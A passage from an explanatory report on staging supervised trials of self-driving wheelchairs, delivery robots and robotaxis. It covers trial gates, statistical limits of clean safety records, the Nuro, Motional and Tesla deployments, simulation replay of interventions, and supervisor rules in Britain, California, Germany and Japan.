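| 5. Fewer supervisors | How often devices need help and how long they wait | Whether anyone would notice a danger that a device missed |
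| 6. No supervisor on board or alongside | How the device performs by itself | Failures too rare to have happened yet |

In its 2023 code, the UK government recommends that every version of the software should typically go through bench testing and simulation, then a closed track or private road, and only then a public place. It also warns organisers not to rely on public trials to produce the full range of situations a vehicle must handle. For example, a team can use a dummy to stage 50 tests in an afternoon of a child running out from behind a hospital bed, which may not happen once in a month of public driving.

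The newsletter Understanding Robots argues the opposite, that even tens of millions of miles on a private track would show little because public roads are far more chaotic. The two views are compatible, since engineers can stage only the failures they think of, and public trials reveal others. A good trial therefore turns every surprise in public into a simulated scenario and a closed-site test for the next version.

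### Changing one thing at a time

Risk also rises with speed, crowding, rider vulnerability and longer operating hours. Raising a wheelchair's speed from 3.5 to 6 km/h nearly triples its kinetic energy. Longer hours bring low sun, wet floors and tired supervisors.

Suppose the supervisor of a self-driving wheelchair has to stop it about once every ten hours. The team then raises the speed, extends the trial into visiting hours, starts carrying patients and installs new software, all at the same time. The supervisor now stops the chair once an hour. Any one of the four changes, or any combination of them, could be responsible. If the team had changed only the speed, it would suspect that first, and could check by slowing the chair down again to see whether the extra stops disappeared.

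Raising one risk at a time is slow, and it can leave a problem undetected until late in the trial. A wheelchair may cope with high speed in an empty corridor and with crowds at low speed, but fail at high speed in a crowd. The first day that combines high speed and crowds therefore needs as much supervision as the first day in public. Organisers can also reduce one risk while increasing another, for instance by slowing the wheelchair down when they withdraw its attendant. Failures are still fairly easy to trace, because the lower speed is unlikely to have caused them.

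Official guidance covers some of these risks. According to iTnews' *Guidelines for Australian driverless vehicle trials released*, Australian organisers must submit a traffic management plan that covers vehicle density, pedestrians, signs and route complexity. *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020) lists hospitals and schools as examples of high-risk areas that organisers should look for when assessing a route. That document is the first edition of PAS 1881, the British specification for safety cases, which BSI has since revised twice.

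### The gate between two steps

A gate is a decision about whether a trial may move to its next step. Beforehand, the organiser writes down what evidence is needed, who will judge it, and which events will pause the trial or return it to an earlier step.

Fowler requires most of these elements. Before a public trial, the safety case must include the earlier tests, their pass criteria and results, and the procedure or criteria for releasing the device. If the organiser relies on simulation, the safety case must compare the simulated surroundings with the real ones. It must also set abort criteria, meaning the type or severity of incident that halts the trial until a safety review is complete, and name a person responsible for keeping to the safety case.

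Fowler leaves the thresholds to the organiser. One team might require 1,000 close encounters with pedestrians without a missed intervention, and another might accept 50. Writing the threshold down before seeing the results makes it harder to lower later, for example when the chair has completed only 600 encounters and a press visit is days away.

Who approves a public trial depends on the country. In Britain, an organiser that uses a safety driver or remote operator needs no permit, though the UK government expects it to inform officials before the trial and publish a shortened safety case. The organiser therefore largely approves its own trial. Fowler adds one outside check, approval by an ethics committee before any test that could affect the public, but lets the organiser arrange the committee. BSI's 2026 edition added requirements on how organisers review and approve safety cases.

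In Australia, an organiser needs a permit or exemption from a state or territory agency to run a highly automated vehicle on a public road, and must explain how it meets each relevant criterion and why any others don't apply, according to the National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle trial guidelines*. The agencies can attach conditions, such as limiting the trial to certain roads (National Transport Commission's *Guidelines for Trials of Automated Vehicles in Australia*). The first edition of the guidelines also required organisers to report crashes, near misses and public complaints to the agencies, as Computerworld reported. Complaints are useful in deciding whether a trial should proceed because they come from people with no stake in its success.

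In Great Britain, removing the supervisor altogether requires a separate legal process. The law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the government's new pilot scheme as the first lawful route to fully driverless commercial services on British roads. According to Mondaq, operators need a special order from the Vehicle Certification Agency and must show that the driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

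Fowler requires remote supervision to provide at least the same safety, awareness and response times as an alert driver in the vehicle. One person watching five moving wheelchairs can't match that. Fowler suggests that an organiser can also pass by showing that the vehicle can reliably drive within its operating conditions and reach a minimal risk condition without any intervention. An organiser who passes this way has to prove that the device is safe without its supervisor before reducing supervision.

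### What a software update does to old evidence

Evidence gathered with one version of the software may not apply to the next. The UK government expects organisers to record which version each vehicle runs and to test every revision. Fowler requires organisers to classify each change by its effect on safety, validate the system before public trials continue, and monitor what happens afterwards. Changes that may need these steps include those to maps, routes, communications and the number of vehicles.

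Neither document gives a formula for how many old hours still count, which depends on what has changed. New wording on the passenger's screen doesn't affect the evidence about braking. A different braking rate requires new stopping tests and new rides with people on board, but doesn't change how well the cameras detect a child. A retrained detection program is the hardest case, because it may recognise walking frames better and children on the floor worse. The old record of missed people describes the previous program, but tests of the wired stop button remain valid.

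A team can recover part of that record by replaying it. Engineers feed the sensor data from earlier rides into the new program and check whether it misses anyone the old version detected. Replay works well for testing detection but less well for testing driving. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recording can't show how people on the left would have reacted.

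Frequent software updates can make a gate impossible to pass. If the gate requires 200 supervised hours on one version, and the team runs 40 hours a week but updates the software every two weeks, each version gets only 80 hours. The team must then freeze the software for five weeks, run more devices, or justify counting some hours from earlier versions. But a freeze leaves known faults in place, so an urgent safety fix should go in even if it restarts the count.

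Developers can sometimes reuse evidence from one site at another. Just Auto reported that a British safety case framework from 2021 lets them reuse parts of earlier safety cases, including those from abroad. Brake measurements remain useful at a site with a similar surface, but developers can infer little about its pedestrians from records made elsewhere.

### Nuro's robotaxis in California

The most complete recent example of these steps involves cars, which travel much faster than wheelchairs. Nuro supplies the driving software, Lucid builds the Gravity electric SUV, and Uber will offer the rides.

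In October 2025, people were driving the equipped cars by hand on public roads, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Self-driving tests followed in December, with operators supervising the prototypes (PhocusWire, 2026). In April 2026, selected Uber employees began requesting rides through the app, still with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*.

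California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Nuro a driverless testing permit in May. The permit allows testing in two counties, day or night, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) (Electrek). According to EVmagz, Nuro's approvals at that point allowed it to carry passengers with a safety driver or drive with nobody on board, but it couldn't carry passengers without a safety driver or charge fares.

Before Nuro announced driverless road tests on 24 November, it ran empty cars on a closed course in Las Vegas, where they met crossing pedestrians and road users who ignored the right of way (Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante*, 2026). The public tests started in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all in one of the two counties where they are permitted. Employees will ride next, and the companies expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of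 2027 (Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*).

Much of this sequence changes one thing at a time. Nuro added riders while the safety driver was still there, then removed the safety driver with no riders in the car. But Infobae reports that the driverless fleet also has better hardware and software than the cars that ran with an operator. Unless Nuro also drove the improved version for long enough with a safety driver, part of the evidence since December 2025 comes from a different version of the car.

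GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) points out that a passenger in the back seat has nobody to ask why the car has stopped. A screen can explain that the car is waiting for pedestrians, and passengers can contact support or ask the car to pull over. The employee rides will test whether these functions work for passengers, which trials with an empty car can't do, although employees probably know more about the car than a typical customer will.

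Infobae lists road tests, large-scale simulation and the closed-course runs as the evidence Nuro used. Infobae, Engadget and GeekRadar don't report any standard the results had to meet, such as a maximum rate of interventions or a required distance, or who approved the change. The public launch slipped from late 2026, which Nuro's chief operating officer, Andrew Chapin, attributed to refining the product and completing the final permits. The delay suggests that Nuro was willing to move the date, but Chapin's explanation doesn't specify what still had to improve.

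### Motional in Las Vegas and Tesla in Austin

Uber customers in Las Vegas could ride in Motional's cars with a human behind the wheel from March 2026. On 2 December, the companies announced that customers might now get a car with no driver, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Motional was already carrying the public before it offered driverless rides, whereas Nuro planned to put employees in its driverless cars first. Motional's nine months of supervised rides should have shown how customers behave, but only with a safety driver present.

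Motional reduced the risk by limiting the service to the downtown district, designated pick-up points on the Strip, and some shopping and entertainment sites. Its chief executive, Laura Major, says the company will prioritise places with the most demand as it expands. Those places also tend to be crowded, so they may be harder for the cars than the first areas. The report gives no performance threshold for removing the drivers.

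In January 2026, Tesla began operating a few driverless cars in Austin while the rest still had monitors in the passenger seat, according to Understanding Robots. About 25 were driverless by April, and the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision by 20 August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*). California regulators still required a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi. The level of supervision therefore reflects local rules as well as the quality of the software.

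The mixed fleet in Austin could have provided a useful comparison, because cars with and without a monitor drove in the same city over the same months. To make that comparison possible, Tesla would have to publish each group's crashes and miles separately. Crash counts can't show whether removing the monitor made a difference unless the distance driven is also known. Understanding Robots found no good data yet on the driverless cars' safety record. It takes Tesla's expansion as a credible signal that the company considers them safe enough, but outsiders can't check Tesla's reasons.

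A fault also shows up more often in a larger fleet. One that affects one car every ten weeks in a fleet of 25 would affect one every week in a fleet of 250. A company that expands quickly therefore has less time to find the fault before it hurts somebody.

### An illustrative plan for a hospital wheelchair

The following example plan is for a wheelchair that can travel at 6 km/h on a level corridor between a hospital's entrance and its clinics. The thresholds are invented for illustration and are not a standard. An encounter means the chair passes within two metres of a person, and a missed person is someone the chair should have detected but didn't.

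| Step | Place and time | Riders | Top speed | Supervision | Gate to the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated corridor | None | 6 km/h | Engineers | No collision in 10,000 runs with beds, drip stands, glass doors and people on the floor |
| 2 | Closed corridor with dummies | Ballast | 6 km/h | Attendant with a stop control | With the navigation computer frozen, the chair stops within 1.6 m of the press in 30 tests out of 30; each attendant catches 59 staged failures in a row |
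| 3 | Closed corridor | Staff | 6 km/h | Same | No rider slides forward in 50 emergency stops |
| 4 | Open corridor, evenings | Staff | 3 km/h | One attendant per chair | 1,000 encounters, no missed person |
| 5 | Open corridor, evenings | Staff | 6 km/h | Same | 1,000 encounters above 5 km/h, no missed person |
| 6 | Open corridor, daytime | Staff | 6 km/h | Same | 5,000 encounters, no missed person |
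| 7 | Open corridor, daytime | Patients who can walk and use the stop button | 6 km/h | Same | 5,000 encounters, no missed person; no patient hurt or unable to stop the chair |
| 8 | Open corridor, evenings | Same patients | 3 km/h | Nobody alongside; a control room answers requests | 5,000 encounters, no missed person; help arrives within three minutes |
| 9 | Open corridor, daytime | Same patients | 3 km/h | Same | Regular service, with the stop rules still in force |

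Patients who can't walk or use the button could ride after step 7, but only with an attendant and after separate braking tests with suitable supports.

The engineering lead signs off on the first two gates. From the third gate onwards, the hospital's patient safety manager must also sign off. This manager shouldn't report to anyone responsible for the project's deadline. The ethics committee approves the plan before step 3, when people first ride in the chair, and reviews it again before patients ride.

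The plan counts encounters because an hour in an empty corridor tests very little. If the chair meets ten people an hour in the evening and 100 in the daytime, step 4 takes 100 hours and step 6 takes 50. Two chairs running a total of 40 hours a week would finish steps 4 to 7 in seven and a half weeks if nothing goes wrong. Step 6 adds sunlight as well as crowds, so the team should start it on Sunday mornings, when the corridor is bright but quiet.

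The stop rules apply from step 4.

| Event | Immediate response | Before the trial continues |
|---|---|---|
| The chair touches a person, or a rider falls | Staff lock that chair and check around and under it; the other chairs finish at the nearest safe place | A safety review, then a restart at least one step back |
| A stop control fails or stops the chair too late | All chairs leave service | The team repeats step 2 |
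| The chair misses a person, even if the attendant stops it in time | That chair leaves service, and the others do too if they run the same software | The team reproduces and fixes the fault, and the count restarts at zero |
| Attendants make more than two unneeded stops an hour for a week | The trial stays at its current step | The rate falls below the limit |
| Engineers change the detection or route-planning software | The chairs keep the old version unless it is unsafe | Steps 1 and 2 again, then a week at the previous step |
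| A fire alarm sounds or an emergency team needs the corridor | Staff move the chairs out of the way | The hospital reopens the corridor |

Staff should rehearse the last rule before step 4. Fowler describes a trial of passenger pods on a shared footpath in which the team worked out with the emergency services how to disable a pod, get its passengers out and deal with a battery fire. In a hospital, the rehearsal should include a rider who can't stand up and a bed coming the other way.

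The clean record from steps 6 and 7 isn't enough to justify removing the attendant. Even after 10,000 encounters without a missed person, the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in 3,300, at the 95% confidence level. At 100 encounters an hour, that would be about one miss every 33 hours.

Before step 8, the chair therefore needs a proximity sensor that applies the brakes independently of the driving software. With a delay of 0.1 seconds and emergency braking of 1 m/s², the sensor must detect people at least 0.43 metres ahead at 3 km/h and 1.56 metres ahead at 6 km/h. In a busy corridor, someone is often within 1.56 metres of the chair, so it would hardly move. The plan therefore lets the chair travel at full speed only with an attendant beside it. Without one, it travels slightly more slowly than the unescorted chairs at Changi.

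## What a supervised trial can show about safety

A supervised trial measures how safe a device and its supervisor are together. If nobody gets hurt, the device may have worked well, or it may have failed repeatedly while a good supervisor caught every failure. The injury record would be the same in both cases, so the organiser cannot tell from it alone whether withdrawing the supervisor would be dangerous.

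### Two unknowns in one result

The harm rate of a trial is the earlier product of failures and misses, plus the harm that unneeded stops do:

$$h = f m + u s$$

Here $f$ is the number of dangerous failures per trip, those that would hurt someone if nobody intervened, and $m$ is again the share of these that the supervisor misses. The number of unneeded stops per trip is $u$, and $s$ is the chance that such a stop hurts someone.

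Suppose, ignoring unnecessary stops, that a device fails dangerously once in 1,000 trips and its supervisor catches 95% of the failures. The device would then hurt someone once in 20,000 trips during the trial. Without the supervisor, it would hurt someone once in 1,000 trips, 20 times as often.

Now suppose the engineers cut failures tenfold, to one in 10,000 trips, but the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only 70% of them. The trial's harm rate falls by only 40%, to one per 33,000 trips.

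The same harm rate can also come from very different devices.

| Dangerous failures | Share the supervisor catches | Harm in the trial | Harm without the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 95% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 trips | None | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

An organiser who has measured the supervisor's miss rate with staged failures can divide the harm rate by it to estimate how often the device fails. Assuming a high miss rate to be cautious makes the device look more reliable than it is. If the supervisor misses 5% of failures and the organiser assumes 50%, the estimated failure rate will be a tenth of the true rate.

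Unneeded stops usually add little harm. If there are two per 100 trips and one in 5,000 injures a rider, they cause one injury per 250,000 trips. If the riders are frail and one stop in 500 causes an injury, the rate rises to one per 25,000 trips, nearly as much harm as the missed failures cause in the first example.

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the safety case for a road trial must cover both the expected failures and how well supervisors handle failures of that kind and frequency in practice. Supervisors' miss rate on an early prototype therefore needs to be measured again as the device improves.

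### The rule of three

If each trip has a chance $p$ of harming someone, the chance of $n$ trips without harm is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. This drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, so after $n$ trips without harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death.

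For a hypothetical trial of 13,000 trips without harm, this gives the earlier upper bound of about one in 4,300 trips. If that were the true rate, one such trial in 20 would still record no harm by chance. A single injury would raise the bound to about one in 2,700.

The rule assumes that every trip is an independent test with the same chance of harm, but real trips share software, corridors and weather. Suppose the 13,000 trips took place over 480 days, and the chairs have a fault that appears only when low sun shines through one window. Every chair is then at risk on the same days, so for this fault the trial amounts to 480 tests. Under the rule, a bad day could still occur as often as about one day in 160.

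The rule also assumes that somebody records every event. A passer-by with a bruised ankle may just walk on.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object that the rule of three ignores everything known before the count began. In their example, a screening programme for newborns had given about 13,000 correct negative results when the daughter of one of the three researchers tested positive for a rare disorder. By the rule, the test's false-positive rate was at most one in 4,300. With that cautious figure, the baby's chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. Their best estimate of the rate, which drew on what medical experts knew about the test, was one in 14,000. This raised the baby's chance to 5.3%. The cautious figure had made the danger look smaller, just as a pessimistic assumption about a supervisor makes the device look safer.

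One recommended method is to start from an explicit prior estimate of the risk and update it. If earlier evidence about a wheelchair is equivalent to one harm in 10,000 trips, then 13,000 more trips without harm bring the best estimate to about one in 23,000. But when nothing has gone wrong yet, the result depends heavily on the starting estimate, as Winkler and his colleagues show, and in a trial that estimate may come from the company that wants to expand.

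### How far a car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test-driving could prove self-driving cars safe. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years.

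That figure is a minimum, which assumes that the cars never kill anyone. To estimate a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the company would need about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other ways to demonstrate safety before they sold the cars.

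The distances no longer look impossible. According to Understanding Robots, Waymo claims more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, almost exactly RAND's minimum. But it drove most of them in commercial service, and its software changed along the way. RAND's calculation still shows that test driving alone cannot prove a low death rate before a service opens, which is the question it was meant to answer.

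A wheelchair trial would need its own benchmark, such as the injury rate for passengers pushed by porters. If that rate were one injury in 50,000 rides (an invented figure), a self-driving service would need 150,000 rides without an injury to show that it was no worse. At the 230 rides a day implied by Changi's announcement, that would take about 21 months.

### Why counts of interventions mislead

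A record without harm is even weaker evidence that the device is safe on its own than that the supervised trial is safe. If the supervisor catches 95% of dangerous failures, 13,000 trips without harm could still come from a device that fails dangerously about once in 220 trips. The supervisor would have caught about 57 of its roughly 60 failures. To detect that failure rate, the organiser would have to identify those 57 stops among all the others.

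Human interventions can keep many of a vehicle's errors out of its accident record. By April 2016, Google's cars had been in more than a dozen accidents, and the company blamed all of them on humans. But human drivers had also prevented the cars from causing an accident 13 times, Fortune (2016) reported.

Counting interventions doesn't solve the problem, because the count depends as much on the supervisor as on the device. Suppose two airports each run 100,000 trips with identical chairs, and the chairs fail dangerously 100 times at each airport. At the first, alert attendants catch 95 of the failures and also make 1,900 unneeded stops. At the second, bored attendants catch 50 and make 300 unneeded stops. The second airport would report far fewer interventions (350 versus 1,995), even though ten times as many of its failures hurt someone.

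Companies can also lower their count of interventions by choosing easy routes or defining an intervention narrowly. Waymo, for example, has used "disengagement" for any switch out of self-driving mode, while some California rules count only certain safety-related switches. Publishing the count as a measure of progress adds to the pressure on supervisors not to intervene.

### Replaying an intervention in simulation

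Engineers can estimate which interventions were needed by simulating the next few seconds as if the supervisor had done nothing. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with an operator behind the wheel (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020).

Each simulation started from the car's position and speed just before the operator took over, and ran the software version the car had been using on the recorded sensor data. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user, a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision replaced that road user's recorded movement.

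The last step is necessary because other people had been reacting to the operator. Suppose the car starts to slow down for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and drives on, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. A plain replay would show that driver running into the back of the slowing car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

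The simulation showed no contact in more than 99.9% of the disengagements. It showed 29 contacts that the operators had apparently prevented. Another 18 contacts really happened, one of them during a further 65,000 miles driven without an operator. Five of the eight most serious contacts, in which an airbag inflated or would have been expected to, occurred only in simulation, so a count of real collisions would have missed them. The figures don't give the operators' miss rate, though, because in eight of the 18 real contacts another vehicle ran into a stationary Waymo car, which the operator could hardly have prevented.

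If replay reliably showed that none of the stops in the 13,000-trip example was needed, the bound of one in 4,300 would apply to the device itself, however alert the supervisor had been. But Schwall and colleagues describe their simulations as "informative, but not definitive". Their models of other road users give a single response to each situation, whereas real people differ in how fast they react and whether they are looking. The models also belong to Waymo, so outsiders can't easily test them.

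*DRARL* (2025), a paper on training driving software with recorded disengagements, points out another drawback of replacing recorded movements with a model. The modelled road users may never do what made the supervisor intervene.

Simulators that generate video have a similar weakness. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, tested two AI models that predict what a car's camera will show after a given manoeuvre. In one recording, a red car comes out of a side street. When the researchers asked what the camera would have shown if the car carrying it had accelerated, the model predicted a plausible scene without the red car, because it had received only the video from before the red car appeared. Adding evidence from the rest of the recording improved the predictions substantially. The researchers could check the predictions only in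 a simulator, where they could run the same scene twice.

Replay can also give the wrong result when the chair fails to detect someone, which is the failure its supervisor is there to catch. If the chair never detected a child on the floor, and the replay takes people's positions from the chair's detections, the child is missing from the simulation too, and the stop looks unneeded. Somebody has to watch the video and add the child by hand. Predicting movement even two seconds ahead is also probably harder in a corridor than on a road, since a pedestrian can turn round in a single step.

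### Finding failures before a public trial

Many failures can be found without a public trial. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan report results for Autoware, an open-source driving program, from a simulation of the university's Mcity test site. They first tested 14 basic skills, such as following another car or turning right. They ran each situation three times, and Autoware failed a skill if any run included a collision.

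Autoware passed six of the 14 tests. Among those it failed, it collided in under 3% of runs with left turns across oncoming traffic, but in 79% of runs in which a person crossed the road away from a crosswalk. It had no collisions in 50 situations at a crosswalk. Uber's software had the same weakness with people crossing away from a crosswalk when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. A test like this would reveal that weakness without anyone being killed.

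The second test put Autoware in continuous simulated traffic. Serious conflicts are so rare in ordinary traffic that a faithful simulation would spend nearly all its time on uneventful driving, so the researchers made dangerous driving by other vehicles more common and corrected for it afterwards. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by the same team, explains this method, called importance sampling. If the simulation makes a dangerous cut-in 1,000 times as common as it is in real traffic, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash.

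After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The human rate comes from crash records, which leave out many minor crashes. Kalra and Paddock's estimates suggest that including unreported crashes would about double it, but Autoware's rate would still be some 500 times higher. A safety driver would have to prevent about 999 of every 1,000 crashes for the car to match the recorded human rate during a trial.

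The laps also revealed faults that nobody had thought to test for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular position, Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. The team reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions didn't take traffic lights into account.

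The main limitation is that the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it instead of having it use its sensors. The test therefore examined Autoware's decisions and couldn't reveal a failure to detect someone. The measurements are also older than the papers, since Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had already reported the same crash rate in a first version of the study.

The team also drove a Tesla at the real test site, where it passed all ten situations they tried. Ten passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and the researchers present this part only to show that the method works with real cars.

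### Gathering evidence without a supervisor

Simulation, staged failures and replay can help estimate how a device would perform alone, but direct evidence requires letting it operate alone on a large scale. *Understanding Robots* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people want to know that a service is safe before it expands, but the data they need can come only from expanding it.

*Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), a talk on the limits of testing, concludes that bootstrapping schemes won't work the way their users hope. In these schemes, which are common, a company runs a few unsupervised trips and treats a clean record as grounds for running more. But by the rule of three, the upper bound after any number of clean trips still allows an average of three harms in the next batch of the same size. A company that doubles its fleet after every clean month therefore can never rule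 out an average of three harms in the next month.

Starting small limits the harm if the company has badly misjudged the device's safety. If a device injures someone once in 1,000 trips, a first batch of 500 trips would cause an average of 0.5 injuries, and a first batch of 10,000 would cause 10. This is a good reason to expand in steps, with the gates described earlier, but completing those steps proves very little about rare failures.

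*Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation and an open safety culture. This is sensible because a clean test record is much more convincing when the engineering behind it is good. But it leaves a lot to judgement, and a company can persuade itself that its culture makes up for limited test results.

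Another argument is that some early risk is worth accepting for what the company learns. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a model to explore when smaller short-term risks might lead to larger gains later. For cars the possible gain is large, since more than 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads when RAND did its mileage calculation. But the pedestrians who bear the early risk haven't agreed to it and may not be the ones who benefit. The argument is much weaker for wheelchairs and delivery robots, because pushing a wheelchair or carrying a parcel on foot causes very few deaths.

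With slow devices, organisers have the better option of making each failure less harmful before removing the supervisor. An empty delivery robot with soft bumpers, limited to a slow walking pace, could touch somebody's leg without injuring them. The organiser could then count contacts, which happen far more often than injuries, and learn about the device's failures with much less harm. This method needs care when the device carries a rider or operates near people frail enough to fall over, and the results would apply only to the speed tested.

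Sharing data would also reduce the number of people exposed, since each operator could learn from the others' failures. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 employees of self-driving car companies and found little incentive to share. The data are expensive to prepare and reveal how a company improves its software, and the employees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The researchers suggest that companies could share dangerous scenarios on a common simulation platform without revealing how their own software handles them. Without some such arrangement, an airport that withdraws its wheelchair attendants could expose its passengers to a failure that engineers elsewhere have already fixed.

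## What the law asks of the supervisor and who is held responsible

The injury record of a trial can't distinguish the device's mistakes from the supervisor's, but prosecutors and courts have to try to do so after a serious injury. The outcome depends largely on the duties each person and company had beforehand. Lawmakers wrote most of these duties for cars, and the duties often fit wheelchairs and delivery robots badly.

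### The British rule on stop controls

The UK government's 2023 code provides for safety operators as well as safety drivers. A safety operator oversees a vehicle that may have no driving seat or ordinary controls, but must be able to override it at any time. The exception is for vehicles limited to 15 mph and used away from public roads, which need only a person who can apply an emergency stop.

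A delivery robot on the pavement probably doesn't qualify as "away from public roads", however slow it is, because in English law the pavement beside a street is part of the highway. A pod on a private campus would qualify. A wheelchair in an airport terminal is slow enough and off the road, but the government wrote the code for road vehicles, so it may not apply there at all. The organiser would still have a duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to protect the public from the risks of its work.

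The revision of 24 June 2026 may have removed the exception. The Department for Transport's change note doesn't mention the stop control, and simplifying the requirements for safety drivers could mean removing the exception or just rewording it. Until an organiser has checked the current wording, it is safer to assume that the supervisor must be able to take control. The 2026 BSI specification doesn't resolve this, because it covers only supervisors inside the vehicle, and an attendant walks beside the chair.

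A supervisor whose only control is a stop button is still subject to traffic law. Under the 2023 code, the laws against careless and dangerous driving also apply in public places away from roads. On a public road, the supervisor needs a driving licence for that type of vehicle and may not look at a screen unless it shows information relevant to the journey. A display of what the device has detected should be allowed, but an organiser would be wise to check with the police before the trial.

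According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling*, British organisers need no permit to run a trial, but a device that breaks the rules on construction or lighting needs an exemption called a Vehicle Special Order. An exemption for missing mirrors wouldn't change the supervisor's duties.

### California, Germany and Japan

The table compares where the supervisor may be, how many devices they may watch and what they must be able to do.

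| Rules | Where the person may be | How many devices | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code (2023 text) | Inside or outside the vehicle, with a full view of the road ahead | No number, but constant supervision of each vehicle | Take control at any time, or apply an emergency stop under the exception |
| California, test driver | In the driver's seat | One | Take over the driving immediately |
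| California, remote driver | Anywhere except the driver's seat | No number in the definition | Do some or all of the driving in real time |
| California, remote assistant | Anywhere except the driver's seat | No number in the definition | Give advice or new goals, or alert the software that it must reach a minimal risk condition |
| Germany, technical supervisor | At a distance, in regular service | No number in the Act | Approve a manoeuvre or switch off the self-driving function |
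| Japan, operator of a small remote vehicle | At a distance | No number in the Act | Operate the controls reliably without endangering anyone |

California has the strictest rule on where a supervisor sits during early trials, but California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines the driver's seat as any sitting or standing position inside the vehicle from which a person can drive. An attendant standing in a shuttle could therefore qualify if they have a controller that steers, but not if they have only a stop button.

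A manufacturer must test with a safety driver before it tests without one, and cover 50,000 miles in each phase with a car or other light vehicle, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That distance provides little evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury would still be compatible with a rate as high as one injury in about 17,000 miles, nearly 80 times the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case that the manufacturer must also submit.

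Before 2026, California used the term "remote operator" for someone who monitored the vehicle from a distance and might also be able to drive it. In a draft of the new rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the California DMV replaced this term with "remote driver" and added a separate role, "remote assistant". An assistant can alert the software that it needs to stop, but the software carries out the stop, so the alert may have no effect if the software has frozen. The requirements for both roles still apply under the DMV's deployment rules when a service opens to the public.

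Germany allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas through an Act that came into force in July 2021. A detailed regulation followed a year later, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024). The Act created the role of technical supervisor, who doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle can't continue, it must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves or rejects. Like other remote assistance, this arrangement doesn't guard against dangers that the vehicle fails to detect. The Act therefore requires an on-site technical supervisor to monitor tests of driverless functions constantly.

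Germany has had specific rules for remote driving since December 2025. The driver must be at least 21, have held a licence for three years and work for the vehicle's keeper, according to *Germany*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The last condition excludes outside contractors. It also makes responsibility easier to trace, because the same company keeps the vehicle and employs the driver.

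Japan's rules are the closest fit for pavement robots. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has had a category for remotely operated small vehicles, which may be at most 120 cm long, 70 cm wide and 120 cm high. They may travel at up to 6 km/h. They use the pavement, where they must give way to pedestrians and follow most of the same rules. A company operating them notifies the local public safety commission in advance instead of applying for a permit.

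Each vehicle must also have an emergency stop. A button on the robot lets the nearest person stop it without the network delay of a command sent from a control room. Someone about to be hit probably can't reach the button in time, but a bystander can use it to stop a robot that is pushing against a fallen pedestrian.

The Californian definitions, the German Act and the Japanese Act set no limit on how many devices one remote person may handle. That is reasonable for people who only answer requests. But a company could comply with such a law and still assign one person to watch ten moving robots, and nobody can watch that many well enough to prevent collisions.

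### What the EU's AI Act covers

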